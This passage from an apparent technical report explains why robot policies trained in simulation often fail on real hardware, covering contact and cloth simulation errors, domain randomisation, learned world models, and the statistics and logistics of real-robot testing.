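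Even the simplified rules are hard to solve when a hand touches an object in many places, because each force affects the others. Popular simulators therefore relax them. In *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023), Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues rebuilt the contact methods of several simulators and slid a virtual cube across a plane. With the method used in MuJoCo and Drake, the cube bounced slightly as it slid. The method used in RaiSim removed the bounce, but its friction no longer pointed directly against the motion. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) reports that another simulator, Bullet, may stop after a fixed number of calculations and use an unfinished answer.

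Some of these errors shrink with more computation. Le Lidec and colleagues found that the error behind the bouncing was proportional to the time step, so halving the step halves the error but doubles the number of steps. Ambiguities in the contact forces remain. A cube at rest touches the table at four corners, and many combinations of sideways forces at those corners would keep it still. Different solvers return different combinations, which doesn't affect the cube's motion but could mislead a policy that learns from simulated touch.

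### A peg in a tight hole

Small errors matter most when parts fit closely. For example, a round peg 10 millimetres wide has only 0.01 millimetres of clearance on each side in a hole 10.02 millimetres wide.

An error in shape can block the peg completely. Simulators often build curved surfaces from flat pieces. If the simulated hole has 32 flat sides whose corners lie on the true circle, the middle of each side is too close to the centre by:

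5.01 × (1 − cos(180° ÷ 32)) ≈ 0.024 millimetres

That is more than twice the space available, so a peg that fits in reality can't enter in simulation.

Letting surfaces overlap has the opposite effect. Many simulators treat contact as a stiff spring, which pushes back only once the surfaces overlap a little. With a stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre, a push of 3 newtons produces an overlap of 0.06 millimetres, three times the total clearance. A peg that is slightly too wide might therefore slip in.

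Friction can determine whether the peg moves. If the peg lands on a bevelled rim that slopes at 20 degrees and the robot pushes straight down, it slides towards the hole only when the friction coefficient is below tan 20°, or about 0.36, so it would slide at 0.3 but stick at 0.4.

Reinforcement learning makes such errors worse, because it rewards whatever works in the simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can score well by exploiting mistakes in the model. For example, it might learn to force the peg into the wall of the hole, which would jam a real peg.

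### Cloth, cable and food

A simulator can describe where a rigid box is with six coordinates, three for position and three for orientation. Cloth needs far more. *FabricBench* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) timed simulators on a T-shirt made of about 9,000 points, which need about 27,000 coordinates. The shirt can also touch itself wherever it folds, so the simulator must check for contact between its layers. The most accurate cloth methods have been about ten times slower than the common ones, though newer versions are faster.

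The simulator also needs values for how much the fabric stretches along and across the weave, and how strongly it resists shearing and bending. Hu and colleagues could take these values from standard fabric tests, but nobody has tested most of the shirts in a laundry basket. Food is even harder to model, since a tomato softens as it ripens and becomes two objects when a robot cuts it. Cables coil, touch themselves and change shape with every pull. Nvidia's *Newton Adds Contact-Rich Manipulation and Locomotion Capabilities for Industrial Robotics* ranks them among the hardest objects to simulate reliably.

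Hu and colleagues recorded a movement that lets two real robot arms reliably grasp, hold and release a T-shirt. They then replayed it 45 times in each of four simulators.

| Simulator | Grasped | Held | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Sim | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Newton, with the VBD cloth solver | 39 | 39 | 0 |
| Newton, with the Style3D cloth solver | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Newton, with Style3D and new contact code | 45 | 45 | 45 |

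In both standard versions of the Newton simulator, the fingers got stuck inside the fabric. One cause is that common cloth simulators check for contact only at the corners of the triangles that make up the mesh, so a finger can slip between them. The new code checks the whole surface of each triangle. Without that check, the robot released the shirt in only 7 of 20 attempts.

Many simulators also let cloth creep through closed fingers when friction should hold it still. Users can compensate by raising the friction coefficient μ, but then fabric wrapped around a fingertip won't slide off, because wrapping multiplies its grip by e<sup>μθ</sup>, where θ is the angle of wrap. With half a turn of fabric, raising μ from 0.5 to 1.5 increases this factor from about 5 to 111.

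Instead of simulating contact forces, earlier simulators often attached the cloth to the gripper whenever the gripper closed near it. This can make a policy look worse than it is. One policy lifted a piece of silk in 19 of 50 attempts under the new contact code but in only 9 of 50 with an attachment rule, because small fluctuations in the gripper command made the simulator drop the cloth.

A simulation error can also make a policy look better than it is. In one version of the simulation, where the bag couldn't exert force on its contents, the robot lifted the bag while the snack stayed on the table. A less careful test would have counted 18 of those 20 attempts as successes.

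The comparison covers one movement, and the researchers wrote the code that performed best. But the standard simulators failed at an ordinary action, and better software corrected the failure.

### Why walking transferred well

Legged robots learned to walk in simulation years before the contact problem was solved. Le Lidec and colleagues credit RaiSim as one of the first simulators whose policies worked on real four-legged robots. It simulated friction inaccurately, so robots can evidently learn to walk despite errors of that kind.

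Simulation works well for walking partly because a walking robot mostly touches the ground with its feet. Its designers know its shape and weight, and the ground usually doesn't bend or move. A foot that lands a centimetre off rarely matters, because the next step can correct for it. Many walking policies also rely mainly on joint and balance sensors, whose readings are easier to simulate than camera images.

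The other reason is domain randomisation. Developers train the policy across many simulations that differ at random in friction, weight, motor delay and other properties. In one simulation the floor might be icy, and in the next the robot might have a heavier body. The policy has to do well on average:

choose the policy π that maximises the average of J(π, ξ) over random settings ξ

Here J is the policy's score and ξ is one set of physical properties. Engineers don't need to know the real floor's friction if the policy works across a whole range of values that includes it.

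A policy can also adapt to the conditions it encounters. In rapid motor adaptation, a second network infers those conditions while the robot moves. If the feet slip more than expected, for example, the policy can shift to a gait suited to a slippery floor.

Randomisation can't supply an effect that the simulator lacks. If the fingers stay stuck in simulated cloth, a policy trained across 1,000 kinds of cloth will still never practise letting go properly. *ConCent* (2026) likewise argues that neither randomisation nor fitting physical values to data is enough when the simulation represents the contacts themselves incorrectly.

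### OpenAI's Dactyl hand

OpenAI applied domain randomisation to a much harder problem in 2018. It trained a policy called Dactyl for a five-fingered Shadow hand, using the equivalent of about 100 years of simulated experience. The real hand typically turned a block to 13 requested orientations in a row, whereas a policy trained without randomisation typically failed at the first.

In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to manipulate a Rubik's cube, automatically widening the ranges of the randomized simulation settings as the control policy improved. A conventional program worked out which faces to turn. The hand solved about 60% of moderately scrambled cubes and 20% of the hardest ones.

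Training a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube took about 13,000 years of simulated experience, more than 1,000 times as long as a 20-year-old has been awake. Computing power replaced a great deal of real practice, but the robot learned far less from each simulated hour than a person learns from a real one, and it was still unreliable after training.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Aljalbout and colleagues consider the sim-to-real gap in performance more important in practice than inaccuracies in the simulation, because a policy can succeed despite them. *DexSim2Real* (2026) measured this performance gap for several ways of training a robot entirely in simulation.

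| Task and training method | Success in simulation | Success in reality | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place, ordinary randomisation | 93.2% | 71.5% | 21.7 |
| Pick and place, new method | 96.8% | 92.3% | 4.5 |
| Insertion, ordinary randomisation | 79.4% | 45.2% | 34.2 |
| Insertion, automatic randomisation | 78.6% | 55.8% | 22.8 |
| Insertion, new method | 87.5% | 78.4% | 9.1 |

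The new method uses a large pretrained model to guide the randomisation and combines several kinds of sensor. It reduced the gap between simulated and real performance on insertion by almost three-quarters. Insertion lost more performance than pick and place with every method in the table, as one would expect if contact is the main difficulty.

*Proprioception-Anchored Cross-Modal Pretraining for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Contact-Rich Assembly* (2026) reports a smaller gap. Its policy had an average success rate of 93.3% on real assembly tasks, 2.7 points lower than in simulation. Each task had only 30 real attempts, so the true success rate for each could easily be ten points higher or lower.

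In *InsertAnything*, Ma, Meng and colleagues (2026) achieved similar reliability with tight holes. They trained policies in simulation to insert pegs of four shapes with a nominal clearance of 0.02 millimetres, less than the width of a human hair. The real robot succeeded in 75 of 80 attempts when it could measure forces at its fingertips, and in 45 of 80 with policies trained without those measurements.

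Touch makes the simulation's accuracy less important. A robot that can feel the rim of the hole doesn't need the simulator to predict exactly where the peg will hit, as long as it has learned which way to move on contact. Ma and colleagues trained a policy for this by varying the friction, the stiffness of the arm and the strength of the force readings. Although it was trained only with a hexagonal peg, that single policy succeeded in 95% of attempts at eight new insertion tasks on a real robot.

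The robot did have help, since it started each attempt with the peg already in its gripper and someone had guided the arm by hand to mark the hole's position. When the researchers deliberately misplaced that mark by 2 to 3 millimetres, success with a hexagonal peg fell to 11 of 15 attempts with touch and 7 of 15 without it.

Hands with many fingers remain harder to train this way. In *Play2Perfect* (2026), a robot hand inserted an object in 10 of 10 attempts with 10 millimetres of clearance, 9 of 10 with 2 millimetres, and 6 of 10 with half a millimetre. Most failures occurred during the final contact, when the fingers hid the object from the camera and errors in the simulated forces mattered most. The tightest hole was still 25 times looser than the one Ma and colleagues used.

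Training in simulation has worked surprisingly well for some cloth tasks. *SimWeaver* (2026), by several of the researchers behind FabricBench, trained a separate policy for each of five tasks on 200 simulated demonstrations. With no real demonstrations, the robot folded a T-shirt in 91% of attempts, flattened a wrinkled one in 83% and picked up silk in all 23.

FabricBench suggests that these successes depend on how the cloth starts out. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 flattened a simulated T-shirt in 82% of attempts when only a sleeve corner was folded. Success fell to 44% when half the shirt was folded over, and to 12% when all four corners had deep random folds. Changing only the colour and pattern had little effect, leaving success at 76%. Even from a standard start, no policy completed a full T-shirt fold in more than 36% of attempts. A policy therefore needs practice with many more arrangements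 of the cloth. Simulation suits this practice because a computer can crumple a shirt thousands of times without anyone having to reset it.

Policies trained in simulation can also fail when camera images change. *Learning to Fold* (2026), by a prizewinner in a garment-folding contest, reports that shrinking the images in two stages instead of one sharply reduced success, although people could barely see the difference. The policy had learned details of the simulator's images that had nothing to do with clothes. In *Learning to unfold cloth* (2026), a robot trained in simulation succeeded in 74% of real trials. Its depth camera became much noisier as the gripper approached the cloth, and the training hadn't prepared the robot for that.

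A policy can do poorly on a real robot for reasons other than a flawed simulation. In *AffordSim* (2026), the best of five policies had an average success rate of 25% on real tasks such as pouring and hanging up a mug. The same tasks were also the hardest in simulation, so the policies probably needed better training to do well in either setting.

### Faster engines and fitted scenes

Newton, the simulator in the T-shirt test, is an open-source project by Disney Research, Google DeepMind and Nvidia, according to the Linux Foundation (2025). Nvidia claims that the main method for rigid objects in version 1.0, released in 2026, runs manipulation tasks 475 times as fast as an earlier version for graphics chips.

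Speed alone doesn't make the physics more accurate, but developers can use some of it for smaller time steps. Newton also addresses two of the problems with simulating the peg. It can take the exact shape of a part from its design file, so a round hole doesn't need 32 flat sides, and it can spread contact pressure over an area instead of a few points. SkildAI is using these features to train robots to assemble racks of computer chips. Nvidia presents this as an example of training that will transfer to real robots, but gives no success rates for them.

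Developers can also fit the simulation to a particular place. Software can reconstruct a kitchen's shape and appearance from photographs, and a robot can push a drawer to find out how heavy or stiff it is. If the physics is still wrong, developers can train a network on the difference between simulated and real movements and use it to correct the simulator. These corrections require real data, though usually much less than training a policy from real experience alone.

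*Enabling Robust Cloth Manipulation via Inference-Time Simulator-in-the-Loop Refinement* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that a better simulator helps a real robot. As the robot folds, the system reconstructs the cloth from a camera image, tries variations of the next movement in simulation and uses the results to adjust that movement. Across two folding tasks, the full system succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts. With Isaac Sim in place of its own simulator and everything else unchanged, it succeeded in 9. The underlying policy without any simulation succeeded in 4.

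In that experiment, extra computation improved the robot's performance without new demonstrations. This worked well only with a good cloth simulator, and the robot still needed a camera to keep the simulated cloth matched to the real one.

### Learned world models

Developers can train a network on video to predict what a camera will see next, instead of programming the laws of motion. Such a network is called a world model if it can also predict the results of different actions. A robot could practise inside these predictions as it would in an ordinary simulator. Inference Magazine gives the example of Google DeepMind's Genie 2, which learned from video games to turn a single image into a scene that stayed consistent for up to a minute.

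World models are attractive for simulating cloth and food because the network can learn from recordings, so nobody has to specify how stiff a shirt is or how a tomato splits. But those recordings are real experience, so world models can't fully replace it, and ordinary video doesn't record force.

Such a network doesn't enforce the rule about gaps and forces either. A predicted finger can pass through the side of a cup, and a cup hidden behind a hand can change shape or disappear. If each predicted image becomes the input for the next, small errors accumulate. An error of a few millimetres makes little difference when a robot is planning which shelf to clear, but it ruins practice at inserting a plug. Inference Magazine likewise finds it easier to imagine these models helping with planning and coarse movements than with fine control.

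FabricBench included two policies that predict future images along with their actions. One, LingBot-VA, averaged 70% across the six simulated tasks, close to π0.5's 77%. The other, Fast-WAM, flattened silk in 64% of attempts but never succeeded after the researchers changed the silk's colour and pattern but not its physical behaviour. Fast-WAM's failure shows that a network can learn to predict images without learning much about how cloth moves. LingBot-VA's success rate on the same test stayed at 86%, so not all policies of this kind have this weakness.

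### What software can fix and what someone has to measure

The gap between simulation and reality has many causes, and a more capable AI researcher could help with some much more than others.

| Source of error | What better software could do | What needs physical measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Contact calculations | Prevent overlap and creep; use smaller time steps | Checks against a few real movements |
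| Shape | Use exact design files | Manufacturing errors, dents and wear |
| Friction and stiffness | Train across a range; estimate values from a robot's movements | At least a few pushes or pulls on unfamiliar materials |
| Camera images | Render light and noise more realistically | The faults of the actual camera |
| Motors and batteries | Model heat, delay and falling voltage | How each part behaves, including as it ages |
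| Durability | Rule out weak designs | Long periods of use |

Contact calculations are the part of simulation that automated researchers are best placed to improve. Hu and colleagues increased the number of successful replays from 0 to 45 by changing the code while keeping the same shirt and recorded movement. An AI system could try thousands of such changes, but it would still need real recordings to check the results against. The researchers knew which simulator was right only because they had watched the real robot let go of the shirt.

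Measuring friction and stiffness requires more contact with the world, but often not much. A robot that lifts an unfamiliar bottle can estimate its weight within a second, and a policy trained across a wide range of weights needs only a rough estimate. Better algorithms could reduce the measurement needed. In a factory, where the parts are rigid and design files exist, stronger AI might therefore make simulation good enough for most training fairly quickly. A kitchen would take longer because it contains many soft objects that nobody has measured, and their properties change as food cooks and cloth gets wet.

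Some events are unpredictable even with an excellent model, because a tiny difference at the start produces a large one later. For example, a simulator can't predict exactly how a dropped towel will land. The robot doesn't need an exact prediction if it can look at the towel after it lands and has practised with enough different heaps.

Simulation is least able to replace real experience when engineers are developing new hardware. The makers of a new tactile skin don't know what wear values to use in a simulation until they have worn some of the skin out. Inference Magazine argues that AI could suggest where to place the sensors, but that a simulation would be an imperfect substitute for seeing how the material holds up after a month of intense use. A laboratory could save some of that time by testing many samples at once and pressing them faster than a working robot would, but it would then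 have to check that rapid pressing damages the skin in the same way as ordinary use.

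## How slow and noisy real-world testing limits progress

Researchers can train a policy entirely in simulation, but they still have to run it on a real robot to find out whether it works. Each attempt takes minutes and usually needs a person nearby, and the result partly depends on luck. A laboratory may therefore need days of testing to learn whether a new idea has helped.

### One test, step by step

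To measure how often a robot arm can put a carrot on a plate, an evaluator arranges them, starts the policy, and watches until the robot succeeds, gets stuck or does something dangerous. The evaluator then records the result and rearranges the objects for the next trial. At two minutes per trial, this produces 30 results an hour.

Those results vary even when the policy stays the same. The evaluator may put the carrot a centimetre further left than last time. Afternoon sun changes the camera image, gripper pads wear smooth, and cameras drift out of calibration. Judges may disagree about whether a carrot half on the plate counts as a success. Many policies also use random numbers to generate movements, so the robot can act differently in two identical scenes.

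More attempts average out some of the noise, but they don't remove bias. If a laboratory tests the old policy every morning and the new one every afternoon, even 1,000 attempts with each won't separate the effect of the policy from the effect of the changing light.

### How many attempts a comparison needs

If the robot succeeds in 16 of 20 attempts, its observed success rate is 80%. Its true rate, meaning the rate over an unlimited number of attempts, could be quite different. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the true rate, based on the observed rate p and the number of attempts n:

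(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

If a robot succeeds in 16 of 20 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 58% to 92%, using the Wilson method. A robot that fails about 40% of the time and one that fails less than 10% of the time could both plausibly produce this score. With 160 successes in 200 attempts, the interval narrows to between 74% and 85%.

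Comparing two policies takes even more attempts, because both scores are uncertain. If their true success rates are p₁ and p₂, each policy needs roughly this many:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 80% and 85%, n is 7.84 × 0.2875 ÷ 0.0025, or about 900. The table shows what other comparisons would require.

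| True success rates | Attempts per policy | Robot time for both, at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 80% | 36 | 2.4 hours |
| 80% and 90% | about 200 | 13 hours |
| 80% and 85% | about 900 | 60 hours |
| 98% and 99% | about 2,300 | 150 hours |
| 99% and 99.5% | about 4,700 | 310 hours |

Testing therefore takes longer as robots improve. Detecting that a method halves the failure rate takes 13 hours if the rate falls from 20% to 10%, but more than ten times as long if it falls from 2% to 1%.

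Few laboratories test this much. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) report that laboratories usually run 10 to 60 attempts, mainly because people have to reset the scene and large policies run slowly. With so few attempts, researchers can easily choose the wrong policy. Suppose a laboratory tries ten variants of a policy, 20 times each, and all ten have a true success rate of 80%. There is about an even chance that at least one scores 95% or better. The laboratory may then publish or build on an improvement that doesn't exist.

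### Toyota's large test

The Toyota Research Institute study that Rivière and Denain cite as evidence for broad pretraining was also an attempt to test robots properly. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations and fine-tuned it for individual tasks. Comparing it with single-task models took about 1,800 real attempts and 47,000 simulated ones. Each policy made 50 attempts at each real task under each set of conditions, and usually 200 at each simulated task.

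For each starting arrangement of objects, the evaluator ran every policy once, in random order, so that a change in lighting affected all the policies about equally. The evaluator didn't know which policy was running. To recreate an arrangement, the evaluator moved the objects until the live camera image lined up with a reference picture. The researchers also tried to choose tasks that policies would complete about half the time, since a task that every policy completes can't be used to tell which is better.

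Evaluators answered yes-or-no questions about each attempt, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. Other people rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real-world attempts, some of which came from earlier rounds of testing. They disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3% of cases and with the answers to individual questions in 6.3%.

The fine-tuned models did better overall, and they needed only a fifth to a third as much data to match the single-task ones. For setting a breakfast table, a model fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations outperformed a single-task model trained on all of them. The advantage was larger in unfamiliar conditions. Of 16 simulated tasks included in the pretraining, the fine-tuned model was clearly better on three under normal conditions, and on ten after the researchers changed things such as the lighting, colours and camera positions.

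Results for individual real tasks were less clear. The researchers tested five long tasks that were new to the pretrained model, such as coring and slicing an apple. With 50 attempts per policy, they established a difference in success rates on only two. By the formula above, 50 attempts are enough to reliably detect a rise from 50% to about 76%, but not a much smaller one. When the researchers instead counted how many steps of each task the robot completed, they found a clear difference on four of the five.

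Barreiros and colleagues warn that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise. They also found that routine choices, such as how to scale the training data, often mattered more than the new designs researchers want to test. Researchers who change both at once might credit the wrong one for an improvement.

Even Toyota's researchers couldn't afford to repeat their real-world tests when they discovered that a programming error had scaled some of the pretraining data incorrectly. They measured the error's effect in a smaller simulated experiment instead. It made little difference under normal conditions, but the corrected model did better in unfamiliar ones. They also didn't measure how much the results would change if they trained the same model again from a different random start. A language-model laboratory that found a similar error after training could at least rerun its tests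 overnight.

### Stopping early

A laboratory can save attempts by stopping as soon as the answer is clear, but this isn't safe with an ordinary statistical test, which assumes that the number of attempts was fixed in advance. If researchers check the results after 50 attempts, see no clear difference and run 20 more, they raise the risk of finding a difference that isn't real.

Sequential tests let researchers check results repeatedly during an experiment. Snyder and colleagues designed one that calculates, before testing begins, which scores would justify stopping after each round. It spreads the 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist over all the rounds. In a towel-folding experiment, two versions of a policy succeeded in 56% and 92% of attempts. The test needed only about 20 of the 50 planned attempts with each version to tell them apart.

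The savings disappear when two policies have similar success rates. On a task much like the carrot example, the open robot models Octo and OpenVLA succeeded 68% and 76% of the time, and 100 attempts each were not enough for the test to show which was better. The formula above suggests that detecting a difference of this size takes about 490 attempts per model.

Giving partial credit helps more. A robot that completes five of six steps has done better than one that never moves, though both have failed the task. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe a sequential test that uses scores between 0 and 1. It starts with an evidence value X of 1, and after each pair of attempts it multiplies X by:

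1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score)

The factor ξ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly each result counts. If ξ is 0.5 and the new policy scores 0.8 against 0.4, X grows by a factor of 1.2. After 17 such results in a row, X passes 20, the threshold for concluding that the new policy is better. If the new policy is no better, X doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20.

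The researchers applied this test to Toyota's results on the five long real tasks, which had taken 500 attempts. A sequential test of success alone would have needed 376 attempts, and the version with partial credit would have needed 286. On the matching set of simulated tasks, the total fell from 2,000 to 598. Partial credit also settled the apple-slicing comparison after 29 attempts per policy, whereas success alone hadn't settled it after 50. No method could tell the policies apart on installing a bicycle's brake rotor.

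However, partial credit can rank policies differently from success rate. A policy that usually gets most of the way through a task might finish it less often than one that either succeeds or fails early. A researcher looking for promising methods would probably still prefer the first policy, but a customer would want the one that finishes more often.

### Sharing tests between laboratories

A laboratory that tests robot policies in only one room may learn only which policy works best in that room. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of seven universities that share the testing and use the same model of robot arm. On request, a central server sends an evaluator two policies without their names. The evaluator chooses any scene and task, runs both policies from nearly the same starting position, scores each one's progress from 0 to 100 and says which did better.

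The server combines these verdicts into a ranking, as chess ratings do with the results of games. In the simplest version, each policy has an ability score, and the chance that policy A beats policy B depends on the difference d between their scores:

chance that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−d</sup>)

If d is 1, A should win 73% of the time. RoboArena's version also estimates task difficulty, because two policies may look equally good on a task that is too easy or too hard for both.

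To check RoboArena's rankings, evaluators ran all seven policies on each of 612 comparison tasks, or 4,284 attempts in all. About 100 paired comparisons, or 200 attempts, were enough to produce a ranking close to the full one, and closer than that of a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per policy. RoboArena had an advantage in this check because the full ranking came from the same scenes and tasks as its own comparisons. Still, it is plausible that variety matters more than repetition in a test, as Lin and colleagues found for training data.

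Researchers were still using RoboArena's leaderboard in October 2026. RoboDojo, the benchmark on which GPT-6 Astra did well, instead keeps its robots in one place and runs policies submitted from elsewhere. Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that RoboArena's network is poorly suited to measuring the effect of a single change, such as a new camera angle, because evaluators vary everything else too. RoboArena also produces a ranking, from which a factory manager can't tell whether the best policy is good enough to use.

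### Robots that reset and score themselves

Testing robots takes a lot of human labour. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) reports that testing OpenVLA against its rivals took more than 2,500 attempts and over 100 hours of people's time. Its system replaces the human evaluator with two trained networks. One judges from the final camera image whether the robot succeeded, and the other is a policy that puts the objects back.

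Setting up a new task takes one to three hours of human work. Someone spends less than ten minutes steering the robot to collect about 1,000 example images for the scoring network. They then record about 100 demonstrations of resetting the scene. After that, one station can run 500 attempts a day and needs human help about three times, for example when an object falls out of reach. At that rate, the 1,800 attempts needed to tell an 80% success rate from 85% would take less than four days. The designers report that the results closely matched those of human evaluators.

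The original system handled five short, easily undone tasks, such as opening a drawer and moving a cloth. Google DeepMind's *RoboCat* (2023) had used a similar method, pairing tasks such as inserting and removing an object so that each reset the scene for the other. Robots can't undo some tasks, such as cutting an apple, and Toyota's evaluators found liquids, food, soft objects and crowded scenes especially hard to reset even by hand.

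Long tasks are also hard to test because the robot may stop at any step and leave a different mess each time. *From Rollout to Reset* (2026) describes a system called HALTER that looks at what the policy has left behind and plans a suitable reset. The paper also notes that rigorous tests still rely on people to judge the results. Automation has made simple tests easier to run, but tests of the household tasks that companies most want to sell are among the hardest to automate.

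### Ranking policies without a robot

Simulated attempts can be faster still, but they help choose between policies only if their scores match real ones. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) measures this match by the correlation between success rates in the real world and in a world model. A correlation of 1 means the two rates rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

Conventional simulators have a mixed record of predicting real-world performance. AutoEval compared real tests with SIMPLER, which reproduces real test scenes in detail, and found that SIMPLER's errors affected some policies more than others, making its rankings inconsistent. In Toyota's study, robots unexpectedly did better at two tasks in reality than in simulation, partly because the simulator stopped the robot at a time limit, while human evaluators let it keep trying.

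*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports the best result for a world model, a correlation of 0.983 with real success rates for six policies from RoboArena, each with 90 attempts. But the world model received each policy's sequence of movements and only had to predict what would follow. A full replacement for real testing would require the policy to choose each movement from the world model's predicted images, where small errors can build up.

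A high correlation can also hide errors that matter. Suppose the policies' true success rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The typical error left after correcting for any consistent bias is then:

20 × √(1 − 0.983²) ≈ 3.7 points

The estimated difference between two policies would be off by about 5 points, as much as the gap between 80% and 85%. Running the world model a million times wouldn't reduce this error, because it comes from the model's predictions and not from chance.

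Other recent tests show how these errors arise. The world models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier than they were in reality, though the comparison used only five real attempts per policy and task. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that ordinary world models sometimes showed a successful grasp after the robot had missed. Further training reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a conventional simulator. In *PrimeSim* (2026), which also used a simulator as its reference, a new model ranked eight policies correctly, but an older type of model underrated the three best by 12 to 18 points, so a laboratory that relied on it might discard its best policies.

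How closely a world model's results match real ones also depends on the task and on how the model is run. *Physical Canvas* (2026) raised the average correlation with real results on four tasks from 0.60 to 0.89 by training its model of vision and touch to track the physical state of the scene. The improvement was large for handling a test tube and minimal for a Rubik's Cube. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested six world models on a real humanoid's attempts to sweep up trash and collect clothes, and no model was the most accurate throughout. Some of the world models in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) ranked Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of the real ranking, when they were sped up by using fewer calculation steps.

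World models are already good enough for a first round of selection. A laboratory could try 100 variants in a world model and test the best five on real robots. It would still need real attempts to choose among those five, and these tests take the longest because the differences are smallest.

### What more robots can and cannot fix

Language models are much easier to test. A program can check a mathematical answer or run tests on a piece of code, and every attempt can start from an identical copy, so nobody has to reset anything. If, for illustration, each attempt takes a minute and the laboratory runs 1,000 at once, the 1,800 attempts needed to tell an 80% success rate from 85% take two minutes. A single robot would take 60 hours at two minutes per attempt. The difference is smaller for tasks that take a language model hours, but the laboratory can still run many copies at once.

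A robotics laboratory can also run attempts in parallel. Sixty robots could finish those 60 hours of testing in one hour if there were enough people or automatic systems to reset the scenes. The robots would also have to be alike, because differences between stations can add noise to the results. Toyota's test stations, for example, differed noticeably in their camera and robot configurations. Meeting both requirements is mainly a problem of money and organisation.

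More robots also help to show that a policy is reliable. If a robot's true success rate is 99.9%, the chance of n successes in a row is 0.999<sup>n</sup>. This falls to 5% when:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000

A laboratory that sees no failures in 3,000 attempts can claim at least 99.9% reliability with 95% confidence. At two minutes each, the attempts take 100 robot-hours, or one hour with 100 robots. Showing 99.99% reliability in the same way takes about 30,000 attempts, or 1,000 robot-hours.

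A good robot can fail this test through bad luck. One that fails once in 10,000 attempts on average has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000. Allowing one failure lengthens the test to about 4,700 attempts. The scoring must also be very accurate. If judges were wrong as often as Toyota's two groups disagreed, they would mis-score about 70 of 3,000 attempts, while a robot with 99.9% reliability would fail about three.

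Testing more robots at once doesn't reveal the effects of wear any sooner. A robot hand might make 300,000 grasps in a month of warehouse work. Thirty new hands could make that many in a day, but none would show how a hand performs on its thirtieth day.

Testing more robots also doesn't reveal a rare failure if the test never creates the conditions for it. A thousand robots in identical test kitchens might never encounter a wet floor or a child who grabs the cup. Three thousand successes in one kitchen are weak evidence that a robot will work in another, so a company that sells home robots has to count homes as well as attempts. Even if Figure's robots had worked perfectly in all 30 of the homes where it tested them, the company could have concluded with 95% confidence only that they work in at least about 90% of similar homes.

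Changing the policy adds another problem, because the 3,000 successes were recorded with the old version. The new one may be better on average and still fail at something the old one did reliably. Toyota found that fine-tuning made a simulated robot much worse at turning a cup upside down, and in almost half the attempts the robot never moved from its starting position. A company that updates its policy every week must either repeat the reliability test every week or assume that most of the old evidence still applies.

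Robots in commercial use can make far more attempts than robots in a laboratory. Ambi Robotics' machines, for example, have sorted 100 million packages, which is enough to reveal failures that happen once in a million attempts. But a company can gather evidence this way only where customers will tolerate the failures, which is much more likely when robots handle parcels than when they lift patients.

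## How roboticists' diagnoses have changed

Much of the evidence about what limits robots comes from roboticists' own judgement, which has changed several times. Over six decades, leading researchers have blamed planning, internal models, slow computers, incompatible software, learning methods and a shortage of data.

### From Shakey to learning algorithms

From 1966 to 1972, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute built Shakey, a wheeled robot with a television camera that pushed blocks around specially prepared rooms. Nils Nilsson, one of its designers, wrote in 1969 that the project concentrated on programs to interpret what the robot sensed, store information about its surroundings and plan its actions. Many later robots carried out these steps in the same order.

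Rodney Brooks came to think that the stored model was the problem. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he argued that a simple robot does better to "use the world as its own model." His insect-like machines linked sensors to movements fairly directly, without a map or a plan. At about the same time, Hans Moravec was blaming the field's difficulties on slow computers.

In 1984, Martial Hebert, now dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, joined a project there on self-driving vehicles for DARPA, the US military's research agency. In Automated's *Martial Hebert on Why Self-Driving Cars Took So Long* (2026), he recalls a six-wheeled machine that tried to find its way along the campus pavements. He says DARPA's deeper aim was to find a task hard enough to force a revolution in computing.

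In the 2000s, roboticists turned their attention to shared tools. According to the 2009 paper that introduced ROS, a free set of robot software, robots' hardware varied so much that laboratories could rarely reuse each other's programs. The company behind ROS, Willow Garage, also built the PR2, a successor to Stanford's PR1, and placed 11 with research groups in 2010 so that the groups could work on the same type of robot.

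In the 2010s, many researchers decided that robots should learn skills instead of following programs. Sergey Levine of Berkeley and Google, who had already tried this on a large scale, told Legaspi (2018), in *Designing Ethical Robots to Better Society*, that a major goal of the field was to get robots to "autonomously learn how to perform a task."

### Google's arm farm

Levine (2016), in *Deep Learning for Robots*, made a complaint similar to Brooks's. Robots that sense, build a model, plan and then act tend to fail in cluttered places, because their perception is imprecise and their models are always partly wrong. Levine wanted robots to keep watching and correcting their movements, like a tennis player serving a ball, and to learn from experience which visual cues to use.

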